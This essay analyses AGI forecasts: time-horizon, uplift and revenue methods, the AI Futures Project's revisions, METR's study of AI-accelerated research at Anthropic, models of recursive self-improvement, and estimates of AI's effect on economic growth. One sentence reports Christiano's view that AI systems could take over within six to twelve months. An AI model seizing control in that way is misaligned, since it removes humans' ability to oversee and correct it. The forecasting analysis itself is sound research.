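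By November 2026 an uplift of 2 looked low for at least one company. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) works back from METR's study of Anthropic to a rough estimate that AI makes the company's researchers ten times as fast, and staff informally report about twelve times. If the uplift was 10 in November and Kokotajlo's other inputs are unchanged, the Automated Coder would arrive in April 2027. However, Cotra's figure covers all research work, while Kokotajlo's covers only coding. The threshold of 20 may also be too low if engineers can become ten times as fast while the company still needs them.

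The project's third method uses revenue. The leading AI company's annualised revenue (its latest monthly revenue multiplied by twelve) has grown tenfold for every 15 points on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), a score that combines many benchmarks. The forecasters extend this relationship to the revenue they expect a company to have when it has just built an Automated Coder. A tenfold error in that figure would move the date by a year if revenue kept growing tenfold annually, or by about 15 months if growth slowed to sixfold, the middle of the range they consider likely. Revenue is an indirect guide to ability because it also depends on profit margins and on how much computing power a company reserves for customers.

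Kokotajlo's forecasts from time horizons, uplift and revenue gave nearly the same date, which he found striking because he had guessed the inputs without calculating the results. The agreement deserves some weight, but less than it would if the forecasts were independent, because he guessed the inputs to all three and the uplift and revenue estimates both rely heavily on Anthropic. The forecasts are also for the automation of coding, and AGI could come considerably later.

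### Asking researchers and forecasters

A forecaster can instead ask experts for a date that takes everything into account. The largest recent survey, from 2023, questioned thousands of AI researchers. Their median dates were 2047 for AI outperforming people at every task and 2116 for automating all labour. The same questions had produced medians of 2060 and 2164 a year earlier. Sarma and colleagues add that the way a survey frames its question can shift the answer by ten to fifteen years, even when the definition stays the same.

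These results are now mainly of historical interest. The researchers answered in the year GPT-4 was released, and METR puts that model's 50% time horizon at under four minutes. Their answers are also unstable, since the group's median moved 13 years in one year, and building AI systems gives researchers little practice at predicting dates decades away. The survey is still a useful warning, because it shows that many people who knew the technology well didn't expect AGI before the 2040s.

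Forecasters on Metaculus once expected both "weak" and "strong" AGI to be about fifty years away, but by 2025 they expected both in about five years, or around 2030. Some of the questions require the AI to control a robot, which the definition of AGI used here does not. Metaculus records participants' scores, which gives them a reason to be accurate. But nobody can yet check how well they forecast AGI, and people with a good record on elections or company results may not be as accurate about AGI. Sarma and colleagues give more weight to the direction of change, because surveys, markets and models based on computing power all moved towards earlier dates. That pattern is informative, although many of the people involved were watching the same new AI models.

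### The AI Futures Project's changing dates

The AI Futures Project has published its reasoning and revisions more fully than most forecasters. Its AI Futures Model, released in December 2025, simulates the growth of effective compute. The forecasters use time horizons, uplift or revenue to estimate how much effective compute an Automated Coder would need. In each simulation, computing power, human researchers and AI assistance determine how fast software improves, and better software makes the AI assistance more useful. Running the simulation many times with different inputs gives a range of dates.

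Each forecaster then adjusts the range by judgement. AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) argues that a model helps forecasters combine many considerations, but that their views should also reflect arguments the model omits. With Brendan Halstead's inputs in August 2026, the model gave a 70% chance of an Automated Coder by January 2030 and nearly 90% by January 2035. Halstead thought this overconfident and lowered the figures to 60% and 80%.

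The milestone has changed along with the dates, so the rows of this table are not all comparable:

| Published | Milestone | Kokotajlo's median | Lifland's median |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | AGI (Kokotajlo), superhuman coder (Lifland) | 2028 | 2030 |
| December 2025 | Automated Coder | Late 2029 | Early 2032 |
| April 2026 | Automated Coder | Mid-2028 | Mid-2030 |
| August 2026 | Automated Coder | November 2027 | January 2030 |
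| November 2026 | Superhuman AI Researcher | 2027 | 2027 |

The "superhuman coder" described in April 2025 was a slightly stronger version of the Automated Coder. A Superhuman AI Researcher is a higher bar than either, since a company that had one would rather rely on automated researchers alone than on the best human researchers without AI.

Even when *AI 2027* came out, its dates differed from the team's median forecast. In the AXRP podcast interview *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), Lifland explained that the dates were close to Kokotajlo's median when the team began writing. That median had moved later by publication, though the team still regarded 2027 as one of the most likely years.

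The December 2025 forecast gave later dates. It came with the new model, after a year of fast but fairly steady progress. In *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, Ryan Greenblatt (2025) writes that he had seen reasonable arguments for a much faster year, with horizons reaching eight hours by August. Companies greatly expanded reinforcement learning and trained several models much larger than GPT-4, but no very large jump followed. Horizons doubled about every 135 days, compared with 185 days in 2024.

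About three months later, the forecasters moved their dates earlier by about a year and a half. AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) attributes the change largely to new time-horizon data. Kokotajlo shortened his estimate of the time horizon's doubling time from 5.5 months to 4, and Lifland shortened his to 4.5. Kokotajlo also reduced the 80% horizon he thought an Automated Coder would need from three years to one, because Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him so much. At a four-month doubling time, that reduction brings the date forward by about six months, but it is based on his judgement of one model rather than a measurement of the threshold.

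By August the project had added uplift and revenue, and its medians had moved slightly earlier again. The forecasters' full ranges differed much more than their medians. Kokotajlo put an 80% probability on an Automated Coder arriving between January 2027 and April 2030. Halstead's range ran from January 2027 to January 2050, and Lifland's from June 2027 to October 2070. They nearly agreed on how soon it could arrive, but Lifland saw a one-in-ten chance that it would take more than four decades.

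The largest revision came on 10 November 2026, when Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) all forecast in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that a Superhuman AI Researcher would probably arrive during 2027. They gave top-expert-dominating AI, the strictest common version of AGI, a 35% to 65% chance of arriving before 2028. Kokotajlo, whose dates had been the earliest, had previously given the Superhuman AI Researcher only a 50% chance of arriving before 2029.

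The main reason was METR's study of Anthropic, from which the forecasters inferred that progress at the company was 1.7 times as fast as it would have been without AI. Even Kokotajlo's version of their model had given less than a 4% chance of so large a speedup by November. They therefore kept only the simulated futures that matched the new figure, and in these the median date for a Superhuman AI Researcher was February 2027. Simpler extrapolations gave dates between July 2027 and mid-2028.

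This is a reasonable response to surprising evidence, but it leaves the new date poorly supported. The observation was very unlikely under the model, so the simulations that match it rely on extreme values of its assumptions, and the forecasters have not worked out which assumption was wrong. They published quickly because they thought the matter urgent, and warned that the modelling might contain errors. Outsiders also cannot check much of the underlying evidence, because Anthropic redacted most of what METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) describes as most informative.

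The November dates assume no substantial deliberate slowdown. Lifland and colleagues want companies to pause, or at least slow down considerably, and an international agreement to follow. If governments or companies did substantially slow AI development, the lack of a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 would not refute the forecast.

Other people revised their forecasts in the same weeks. *Quickly, There’s No Time* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel now expects superintelligence by 2030. Christiano, who argued for a gradual takeoff in 2018, now expects very rapid progress very soon and thinks AI systems could take over within six to twelve months. METR's study prompted much of this change, so the new forecasts are not independent.

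### The case for later dates

Tadepalli (2026), in *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027*, largely accepts METR's findings on research at Anthropic but rejects the inference from them to AGI. The AI Futures Model treats expertise in all other fields as a further milestone of AI research. People who expect AGI later usually dispute this, because a system may need data from those fields that AI research cannot supply. An automated researcher might run thousands of coding experiments in a day but would still have to wait months to learn whether a medical treatment or a sales strategy had worked. METR studied only AI research, so its findings give these people no reason to change their minds. Tadepalli also suspects that extra computing power for experiments caused part of the speed-up.

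The argument about data is a strong objection to AGI in 2027 but a much weaker one to AGI by 2041. If a Superhuman AI Researcher arrived in 2028, AGI would come after 2041 only if gathering data and learning the remaining skills took more than thirteen years. That could happen if feedback is slow in most fields and skills transfer poorly between them, but the objection needs evidence of a delay that long.

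*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) instead uses data that OpenAI and Google have published on the tasks their employees give to AI. At an 80% success rate, the horizon was about nine minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI. Estimates for the same models based on METR's chart were 41 and 33 times as long, respectively.

If the time horizon for real work stayed 33 times shorter than the horizon on METR's tasks, it would be about five doublings behind, or 18 months at the recent pace. Naam finds that the gap widened between June and October 2026, which would make the delay much longer. Naam also responds to critics who point out that Anthropic may be well ahead of both companies, and that some of the tasks employees assigned may have been impossible. Impossible tasks would make the horizon look too short, since even a perfect system would fail them.

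AGI by 2041 is still possible even from this much lower starting point. To grow from 16 minutes to a working year, the 80% horizon at OpenAI would have to double about 13 times. Doubling every 14 months would get it there by the end of 2041, and doubling every nine months by the end of 2036. Both rates are slower than the seven-month doubling that METR measured on its own tasks between 2019 and 2025. But four months of data from OpenAI are too few to show whether the horizon on real work will keep growing even at these slower rates. And a system that could finish a year-long project four times out of five might still lack the judgement that many jobs require.

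## Testing whether AI research is speeding itself up

Most forecasts of AGI extend trends from a period when people did nearly all the research. If AI takes over that research, better AI will speed up the work that produces better AI, and the trends may steepen. The main argument for an abrupt arrival rests on this loop, called research feedback, because nothing else gives a reason to expect several years of progress in one. Progress that fast would leave firms and governments very little time to respond.

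An intelligence explosion might not follow once a machine can design better machines, though I. J. Good thought it "unquestionably" would. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) explains that each improvement may be harder to find than the last, or research may get stuck on something that AI can't speed up. Showing that AI helps AI researchers is therefore not enough, because the help also has to grow faster than the difficulty of the research.

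### When feedback accelerates

Let *A* be the level of AI software, measured by how much useful work it gets out of a given amount of computation. Economists often describe its growth with an equation that Charles Jones proposed in 1995 for technology in general:

growth rate of *A* = *δ* × *R*^*λ* × *A*^(−*β*)

Here *R* is research input and *δ* is a constant. The exponent *λ*, which is at most 1, allows for duplicated effort, since twice as many researchers working at once make less than twice as much progress. The exponent *β* measures how quickly ideas get harder to find as the software improves.

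If *R* stays fixed, growth slows as *A* rises. Most industries make up for this by hiring more researchers. But when AI does the research, better software amounts to a larger workforce, because software that is twice as efficient can run twice as many AI researchers on the same chips. Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, therefore replaces research input with *C* × *A*, where *C* is the computation available to run them:

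growth rate of *A* = *δ* × *C*^*λ* × *A*^(*λ* − *β*)

With *C* fixed, growth speeds up as *A* rises if *λ* is larger than *β*, and slows down if it is smaller. The returns parameter, *r* = *λ* ÷ *β*, is the number of times software efficiency doubles when cumulative research input doubles. If *r* is above 1, doubling the research effort yields more than enough new AI labour to double it again.

Suppose the first doubling of *A* takes six months and no effort is duplicated, so *λ* is 1. Each doubling then takes 2^(1/*r* − 1) times as long as the one before.

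| | *r* = 0.7 | *r* = 1 | *r* = 1.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1st doubling | 6 months | 6 months | 6 months |
| 2nd | 8.1 | 6 | 5.1 |
| 3rd | 10.9 | 6 | 4.4 |
| 4th | 14.6 | 6 | 3.7 |
| 5th | 19.7 | 6 | 3.2 |
| Time for ten doublings | 27 years | 5 years | 2.7 years |

Ten doublings make the software about a thousand times as efficient. The three cases look much alike for the first year, which is one reason they are hard to distinguish using early data. At *r* = 1.3 the equation reaches infinity after 41 months. Nobody expects that to happen, and Ord reads it as a sign that some factor missing from the equation must become dominant first.

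Duplicated effort slows the acceleration. If *λ* were 0.5 and *r* still 1.3, each doubling would take about 8% less time than the last, instead of 15% less, and ten doublings would take three and a half years.

### Estimates of r

Researchers estimate *r* from historical data by dividing the growth rate of software efficiency by the growth rate of research input. If both tripled every year, *r* would be 1. Tadepalli (2026) collects the published figures in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*. The central estimates range from 0.83 for computer chess to 1.89 for language models, and include two for computer vision of about 1.2 and 1.3. Only the range for language models, 1.07 to 3.21, is entirely above 1.

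Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), who include staff of OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, calculate in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* that values of 1.2 to 1.9 would make progress ten times as fast within about a year and a half, if AI did all the research and nothing else got in the way. A year of progress at today's pace would then take about five weeks.

These estimates depend heavily on what counts as research input. Tadepalli's central figure of 1.07 is the yearly growth in efficiency (0.92) divided by the yearly growth in laboratory staff (0.86), both on a logarithmic scale. But researchers also had far more chips each year, which could reasonably count as input. If computation for experiments supplied half the research input and tripled each year, as Cunningham and colleagues assume, Tadepalli's method would give 0.94, which implies a slowdown rather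 than acceleration.

### What could hold feedback back

The equation leaves out several things that research needs besides labour, including computation for experiments and the time it takes to train a new model. Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson examine these two in *Will AI R&D automation cause a software intelligence explosion?* (2025), a report for the research organisation Forethought.

A fixed stock of chips can run only so many experiments at once. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher giving a personal view, uses a rule of thumb from Ryan Greenblatt in which the speed of research is proportional to labour^0.55 × computation^0.45. If research input followed that rule, doubling the AI workforce without adding computation would raise research input by only 46%. Feedback would then accelerate only if *r* exceeded 1 ÷ 0.55, or about 1.8, which is above nearly all the central estimates.

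Eth and Davidson reply that better algorithms also reduce the compute each experiment needs. If that compute fell in step with improvements in *A*, the same chips could run more experiments and the threshold would return to 1. This works only if small experiments are informative, and nobody yet knows how far they can be trusted. If methods must be tested at nearly the scale of the largest models, and those models keep growing, experiments will not need less compute. According to Chan and colleagues, the limited data suggest that software alone could not produce an explosion under those conditions.

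Training is also slow, and a large run can take three months or more. Ord shows that capability cannot become infinite by a fixed date unless the time for each round of improvement shrinks towards zero. A minimum training time would still allow a change that any government would call abrupt. If each round takes three months and squares the level before it, a starting level of 2 rises to 4, 16, 256 and 65,536 within a year. Companies can also improve a trained model repeatedly without retraining it from scratch, or use more efficient training to shorten the run.

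Tasks that only people can do are a different kind of limit. If people still have to do some essential part of the research, it will hold everything else up, however cheap AI labour becomes. In Tadepalli's model, unlimited AI labour on a share *α* of research tasks can multiply output by at most

(1 − *α*)^(−1 ÷ (1 − *σ*))

where *σ* measures how easily more of one task makes up for less of another. At *σ* = 0 tasks cannot replace one another at all, and Tadepalli's central value is 0.61.

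| Share of tasks AI can do | Most that output can rise, *σ* = 0 | Most that output can rise, *σ* = 0.61 |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2 times | 6 times |
| 90% | 10 times | 370 times |
| 99% | 100 times | 130,000 times |

The last column shows a ceiling that research would approach only with a vast supply of AI labour. Tadepalli therefore requires AI both to learn new tasks fast enough to keep raising the ceiling and to get cheaper to run fast enough to supply the labour. If AI learned new tasks without getting cheaper, the same chips would have to do more and more work.

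Tadepalli estimates separate returns parameters for learning new tasks (3.45) and for getting cheaper (1.07), and both have to exceed 1. They did in 49% of 200,000 simulations that drew the inputs from plausible ranges. Tadepalli warns against reading the 49% as a probability, because the ranges reflect only disagreement in the published evidence and the model ignores computation for experiments and training.

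Uncertainty about the growth of efficiency accounts for 45% of the uncertainty over whether an explosion occurs, while uncertainty about the growth of time horizons accounts for almost none. METR's time horizons are therefore weak evidence of whether feedback will accelerate, though they are important for forecasting when AGI will arrive. The cost of running a model at a fixed level of ability would be much better evidence, but existing estimates of how fast it falls differ by a factor of ten.

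Data could also run short. Chan and colleagues note that internet text is growing too slowly to support even the current pace beyond 2028. Reinforcement learning can make up for the shortage in coding, mathematics and much AI research, but less easily in fields such as biology, where feedback is slow and costly.

So far *C* has stayed fixed, but better AI could also design better chips and earn the money to buy more of them. The working paper *When does automating AI research produce explosive growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) analyses such linked technologies together, using a grid, or matrix, of how strongly an improvement in each one speeds up the others. As Cunningham and colleagues describe the result, progress accelerates if the matrix's dominant eigenvalue, which measures the loops' combined strength, is greater than 1.

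Suppose, for illustration, that a 1% improvement in software speeds up software progress by 0.7% and chip progress by 0.5%, while a 1% improvement in chips speeds up chip progress by 0.3% and software progress by 0.5%. Neither technology could sustain an acceleration alone, but together they could, because the eigenvalue for the pair is 1.04, which is above 1. Including chips strengthens the feedback loop but also slows it, because new chip designs have to wait for factories.

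### METR's study of Anthropic

Historical estimates of *r* describe human researchers, so directly observing a company that relies heavily on AI is valuable. The most thorough attempt by outsiders is METR's study of Anthropic, published on 5 November 2026 and detailed in Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). The equivalent of two and a half full-time METR staff spent eleven weeks at the company, interviewed about fifteen employees, and examined internal data on benchmarks, training computation, headcount and AI use. Anthropic did not pay METR but did supply free use of its models.

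The main measurement is AECI, Anthropic's internal version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. METR estimates that since October 2025 AECI has risen 1.9 times as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025. That amounts to nearly two years of earlier progress in one. METR guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration. Applied to the extra speed, that gives 1 + 0.8 × 0.9, or the speed-up of about 1.7 that Lifland and colleagues attribute to AI. Other readings of the benchmarks give quite different results:

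| Estimate | Speed relative to earlier progress | Speed-up due to AI, if its share is 80% |
|---|---|---|
| Main estimate | 1.9 | 1.7 |
| 95% confidence interval | 1.5 to 2.8 | 1.4 to 2.4 |
| Other choices of analysis | 1.1 to 2.9 | 1.1 to 2.5 |
| Models from all developers included | 1.4 | 1.3 |

METR offers two possible reasons the figure is lower when all developers are included. The older scores for Anthropic's models may have been too low, which would exaggerate their later rise, or Anthropic may tune its models less closely to benchmarks than other companies do.

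Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, notes that the public models alone could fit a single jump at Mythos Preview, with progress at the old pace before and after it. Including unreleased models makes that explanation much less plausible and raises the estimate from about 1.7 to 1.9. The distinction matters because a single jump could come from one good idea or one large training run, whereas feedback should keep progress fast.

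The evidence about the cause is weaker. METR is confident that training computation did not start growing faster, which removes one obvious alternative explanation, but it thinks other factors probably contributed to the acceleration in late 2025. Anthropic redacted the reasoning behind the 80% figure, along with estimates of algorithmic progress and details of bottlenecks. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, reports that METR found no obvious bottleneck to further acceleration over the next year, but outsiders can't check that judgement either.

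METR lists other ways it could be wrong. The earlier rate may have been unusually slow, and the best models now score near the maximum on many of Anthropic's benchmarks, which makes further progress hard to measure. METR also disclosed that one team member had declined a job offer from Anthropic during the period, and that a colleague without that conflict of interest reviewed the person's work.

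Anthropic's own figures are consistent with this. In August the company said publicly that AI was speeding up its research "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version of the document put the central estimate just below two and said the true figure could plausibly be higher. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the document's indicators. This is useful corroboration, but it comes from the same company's data.

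The difference matters because Anthropic's safety policy sets a threshold at a doubling of the rate of progress. Cotra explains that the company meets it when it observes or expects progress at twice the fastest rate it sustained before AI contributed much, and automation is a plausible cause. METR judged in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that the company's mid-July models may already have crossed its early warning threshold. Anthropic announced on 10 November that it had met the threshold for accelerated progress, citing what it expected from future models rather than what current ones had done.

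Every analysis METR tried gave a speedup factor above 1, so Anthropic's progress on well-specified tasks has probably sped up. The best public estimate is that the pace has doubled, mainly because of AI, but this estimate rests more on METR's judgement than on evidence others can examine.

### From doubled progress to tenfold researchers

Cotra argues that if AI has roughly doubled the pace of progress, it must have made Anthropic's researchers much more than twice as fast. The argument has three steps, each of which depends on a testable assumption.

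AI progress comes from both training computation and software. METR found no acceleration in computation, so software must account for all the extra speed. If computation normally grows fourfold a year and software threefold, the logarithm of effective compute grows by ln 4 + ln 3, or about 2.5, a year. If that rate doubles to 5.0 and computation still contributes 1.4, software must contribute 3.6 instead of 1.1, so software progress must be 3.3 times as fast. Cotra gets 2.5 to 3 from slightly different figures and widens this to 2 to 3 to allow for uncertainty about AI's share. This step is fairly safe if the index rises linearly with the logarithm of effective compute, as it has in the past.

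Software research in turn needs experiments as well as labour. Cotra assumes the two matter equally, so the speed of software research rises with the square root of labour. Making it two to three times as fast requires four to nine times as much labour. This assumption affects the estimate more. Greenblatt's exponent of 0.55 for labour would require 3.5 to 7.4 times as much labour, while an exponent of one third would require 8 to 27 times as much.

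Finally, faster progress uses up the easy ideas sooner, so keeping software research at double speed requires more labour each month. Cotra therefore raises the estimate to about ten.

The equation for *A* gives a rough check on this step. The table assumes that *r* is 1, that labour and computation matter equally and that nobody duplicates work:

| Overall speed-up due to AI | Speed of software progress needed | Uplift needed at first | Uplift needed after three months |
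|---|---|---|---|
| 1.3 | 1.7 | 2.8 | 4 |
| 1.7 | 2.6 | 6.7 | 16 |
| 2 | 3.3 | 10.6 | 37 |

Tenfold is well within the range, but so are fourfold and much larger figures. The estimate varies this much because each step raises the previous result to a power. The highest figures are hard to believe, as even Anthropic's staff report only about twelvefold. If AI has doubled the pace of research for several months, research has probably been easier to speed up than these assumptions imply, perhaps because *r* is higher than 1 or because labour matters more than computation.

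Cotra compares a tenfold uplift to each researcher living through ten days for every day that passes for everyone else. Hiring ten times as many people would achieve much less, because they would have to coordinate and would duplicate one another's work.

Data on automation suggest how demanding a tenfold speed-up is. According to Chan and colleagues, the share of Anthropic's research and development that AI completes with only high-level supervision rose from 1% in March 2026 to 26% in August. Even if that 26% now took no staff time, AI would have to make people 7.4 times as fast at everything else for them to be ten times as fast overall at the same mix of work. The required speed-up could be smaller if people moved their time towards the work AI does best, or if the automated share has grown since August. But METR found that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions on its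 own to the most important parts of model training, although researchers reported "signs of life".

Kwa estimates the speedup from the amount of code produced. Anthropic reported that in the second quarter of 2026 its contributors merged eight times as much code per day as in 2021 to 2024. If researchers used to spend half their time coding and AI helped with nothing else, their total output would rise by a factor of about 2.8, the square root of eight. The result barely changes if code and other work are easier or harder to substitute for each other, because researchers would shift their time between the two.

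Kwa estimates about 2.5, since AI probably helps least with the most important code. The figure could be as low as about 2 if AI also writes wordier code, but it would be 3.2 if AI made researchers just 1.3 times as fast at everything besides code. Kwa's estimate for the spring is somewhat below the fourfold uplift that staff reported at the time. If staff still overstate the uplift by as much, a reported twelvefold uplift would really be about eightfold.

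Staff reports may mislead by more than that. In a review of an earlier Anthropic report, METR (2026) judged that the company's survey provided little evidence about overall risk, partly because of its small sample and the way it framed its questions. A controlled trial in early 2025 found that AI made experienced programmers about 20% slower, while they believed it had made them about 20% faster. The tools were much weaker then, and the programmers had less practice with them. *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2026) reports that many developers in a later trial refused to work without AI, which probably biased the measured benefit downwards. Controlled trials are usually the best evidence, but they have become very hard to run on this question.

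An uplift between four and twelve fits most of this evidence. Ten is possible, but a forecaster who uses it as an input should also try four.

### Google DeepMind and OpenAI

If current AI generally sped up its own development, progress should be accelerating at other leading companies too. Google DeepMind reported in October 2026 that its own progress had not sped up significantly, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet...* (2026). AI wrote most of the company's production code, but the company's internal index of capability had risen at a steady rate. About 88% of code changes still needed a person to steer or contribute. One model, Gemini 4 Argon, scored above the trend, which the company attributed to extra computation and organisational investment.

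This is the best evidence against a general acceleration, because it combines heavy use of AI with a steady index. It also shows that a company can have AI write most of its code without speeding up its research. However, the report covers a period before the most recent models could have had much effect. *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (The News International, 2026) reports that on 29 November the lab's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, called recursive self-improvement a major factor in its recent gains. An interview remark without figures deserves less weight than a measured index. Both could also be right, since AI could be doing much of the work needed to keep research at a steady pace as ideas get harder to find.

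OpenAI published a different kind of measurement, its record of pretraining loss, in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026). Pretraining loss measures how badly a model predicts text it has not seen, in this case OpenAI's own code. METR calculated in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (2026) that the loss has fallen about seven times as fast since early 2026 as it did from 2022 through 2025. Standard scaling laws would have suggested a slowdown.

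Loss can keep falling after a model has answered every question on a typical benchmark correctly, which makes it a better measure of continued progress. The change is also large enough to be hard to dismiss as noise. But loss falling seven times faster does not mean that useful ability is growing seven times faster, and the figure covers only one kind of text. It also doesn't show the cause, which could be better data, more computation or a few important discoveries by people. The test code might also be unusually easy for later models to predict if earlier models wrote some of it.

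Cunningham and colleagues cite OpenAI's July statement that the share of its research computation going to internal coding agents had risen a hundredfold in six months. Since no share can exceed 100%, it must have started at 1% or less. The company evidently considers the agents worth the computation, but their increased use does not show how much faster its research became.

The companies' measurements are too different to average. Anthropic has the clearest evidence that AI caused a speed-up, OpenAI has the largest change in a single measurement, and Google DeepMind had neither in October. This could be because feedback becomes strong only above some level of ability that companies reach at different times, or because Anthropic and OpenAI each made progress that had little to do with AI. Another year of comparable data from all three would help distinguish these explanations.

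### Whether the loop can sustain itself

A company could double its pace of research once and then stay at that speed. For progress to keep accelerating without more chips or people, each improvement in AI has to raise research output enough to produce a larger improvement next time.

Cunningham and colleagues estimate how much better models must raise research output for the loop to sustain itself. They assume the returns to research are 1, and find that the Epoch Capabilities Index has risen by about 6.5 points each time effective compute grew by a factor of 2.7. Each additional point on the index would then have to raise research output by 1 ÷ 6.5, or about 15%. Claude Opus 4.8 scored one point higher than Opus 4.7, so the loop would have been self-sustaining if switching to the newer model had made Anthropic's research about 15% more productive.

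The actual gain seems to have been smaller. Opus 4.8 scored 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025, when AI gave engineers little measurable help. Even if the fourfold uplift that staff reported in spring 2026 was real, it amounts to a compound gain of 9% per point.

That calculation came out in September, before METR's study. A tenfold gain in research output over the same 16 points would be just enough, at 15.5% a point. But Anthropic's models have gained further points since then, and making researchers ten times as fast does not produce ten times as much research if they share the same chips. Under Greenblatt's rule, that speedup produces about 3.5 times as much research, or a gain of 8% a point. These percentages are averages over almost two years, and the gain from each new point has probably been rising. Chan and colleagues also conclude that the effect has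 not yet reached the threshold but is likely approaching it.

Davidson (2026) draws a similar distinction in *Updates from METR report*. The study persuaded him that AI will automate AI research much sooner than he had thought, but only moderately raised his estimate of the chance that progress will then keep accelerating. It is evidence against some economists' belief that a shortage of computation would cancel out almost any increase in labour, since labour grew and progress sped up anyway. But computation could still become the limit when AI labour is far more plentiful. Davidson expects full automation to make progress two to three times as fast even if progress does not keep accelerating after that.

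An explosion could also be confined to a narrow range of abilities. Cunningham and colleagues point out that the loop needs AI to get better only at AI research. Progress on easily checked work such as software and mathematics might accelerate for years while AI improved slowly at managing people or treating patients. METR's figures for Anthropic cover well-specified tasks, so they fit a narrow acceleration as well as a general one. The narrow system might eventually find a way to learn other work from far fewer examples, which would broaden the acceleration, but nobody has yet shown that it could.

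## Converting AI capability into economic growth

Faster AI research raises output only when firms and households use the results to get more done. Economists' estimates of this effect run from less than 1% in total over a decade to 30% a year. The estimates differ mainly because they rest on different assumptions about how much work AI will take over and how much the remaining work will limit total output.

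### Adding up tasks

The economist Daron Acemoglu gives one of the lowest estimates in *The simple macroeconomics of AI* (2025). He treats the economy as a long list of tasks and applies a version of a result called Hulten's theorem. If a task accounts for 1% of all spending and becomes 20% cheaper, the economy can produce about 0.2% more with the same resources. For AI as a whole,

productivity gain = share of tasks affected × average cost saving

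Acemoglu starts from an estimate that AI could help with about 20% of the work in the American economy. He assumes that firms will find it profitable to use AI for 23% of that work within ten years, which leaves 4.6% of all tasks. In early trials AI saved an average of 27% of labour costs. Labour makes up a little over half the cost of these tasks, so their total cost falls by 14.4%:

4.6% × 14.4% ≈ 0.66%

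The 0.66% is the rise in total factor productivity (output per unit of labour and capital combined) over the decade, or less than 0.07% a year. Output would rise more, by 1.1% to 1.6%, according to MIT's *What do we know about the economics of AI?*, because higher productivity makes extra investment worthwhile. Acemoglu suspects even 0.66% is too high, since the early trials used tasks that are easy to learn.

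The formula works well for small changes, so the main question is whether the inputs are right. *Past Automation and Future A.I* (Jones and Tonetti, 2026) recounts that Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel disputed some of Acemoglu's choices and got 0.7 percentage points a year, about ten times as much. Paid cognitive work accounts for roughly a third of American output. If AI did all of it at a tenth of today's cost, the formula would give a gain of 30% over the decade, or 2.7% a year.

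Acemoglu's estimate leaves out several possible sources of growth:

- AI that speeds up research, and so raises productivity in every later year
- new products, and work that nobody could previously afford to have done
- models much more capable than those in the early trials
- robots and factories that build more robots and factories

*Contra Acemoglu on AI*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, treats research as the most important omission. It argues that even a mild shift towards research based on computation could double productivity growth. O'Neill, Vrizzi and colleagues (2026), in *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence*, note that low estimates generally consider only recent models, such as GPT-4. Acemoglu's figure is therefore a forecast for a decade without AGI and weak evidence about what would happen after AGI arrived.

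### How bottlenecks limit the gain

Bottlenecks can hold back the whole economy as well as AI research. A restaurant still needs cooks, however fast its accountant works. The strength of these bottlenecks again depends on *σ*, the elasticity of substitution. If *σ* is 0.5 and a task becomes 10% cheaper relative to the rest, firms use only about 5% more of it, so its share of their spending falls.

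Jones and Tonetti, both at Stanford, consider an extreme case. Productivity becomes unlimited in tasks that account for a share *s* of today's output, while the inputs to all other tasks stay fixed. Output is then multiplied by

(1 ÷ (1 − *s*))^(*σ* ÷ (1 − *σ*))

At *σ* = 0.5 this is simply 1 ÷ (1 − *s*).

| Share of output with unlimited productivity | *σ* = 0.3 | *σ* = 0.5 | *σ* = 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|
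| 2% (software) | 1.01 times | 1.02 times | 1.06 times |
| 33% (all cognitive work) | 1.19 | 1.5 | 3.4 |
| 50% | 1.35 | 2 | 8 |
| 90% | 2.7 | 10 | 1,000 |
| 95% | 3.6 | 20 | 8,000 |
| 99% | 7.2 | 100 | 1,000,000 |

Jones and Tonetti use an elasticity of substitution between tasks of 0.3, so in their view even unlimited productivity in all cognitive work would raise output by less than a fifth. They cite a review of many studies whose average estimate is 0.3, and newer studies that estimate 0.4 to 0.7. These studies measure substitution between capital and labour, which is easier than substitution between tasks, so the elasticity between tasks should be no higher.

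The history of computing supports the same conclusion. Conversable Economist's *Growth Effects of AI Modest for a Decade or Two at Least* (2026) quotes Jones's remark that an ordinary desk now holds about 100 million times the computing power of the best machines of the early 1970s, though nobody is 100 million times more productive. Jones and Tonetti find that the share of income American businesses spend on computers fell from about 4.3% around 2000 to 3.0%, as expected if *σ* is below 1.

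However, the assumption that other inputs stay fixed makes a large difference. If AI took over all cognitive work, the people who used to do it could do other work. Suppose their labour and the equipment they had used were spread evenly over the remaining two-thirds of the economy, giving each remaining task 50% more inputs. At *σ* = 0.3, output would then rise by 78% instead of 19%. A forecaster who uses the lower figure is assuming that a large part of the workforce does nothing useful. But 78% is an upper limit, because displaced workers can change jobs but cannot replace physical capital such as power stations.

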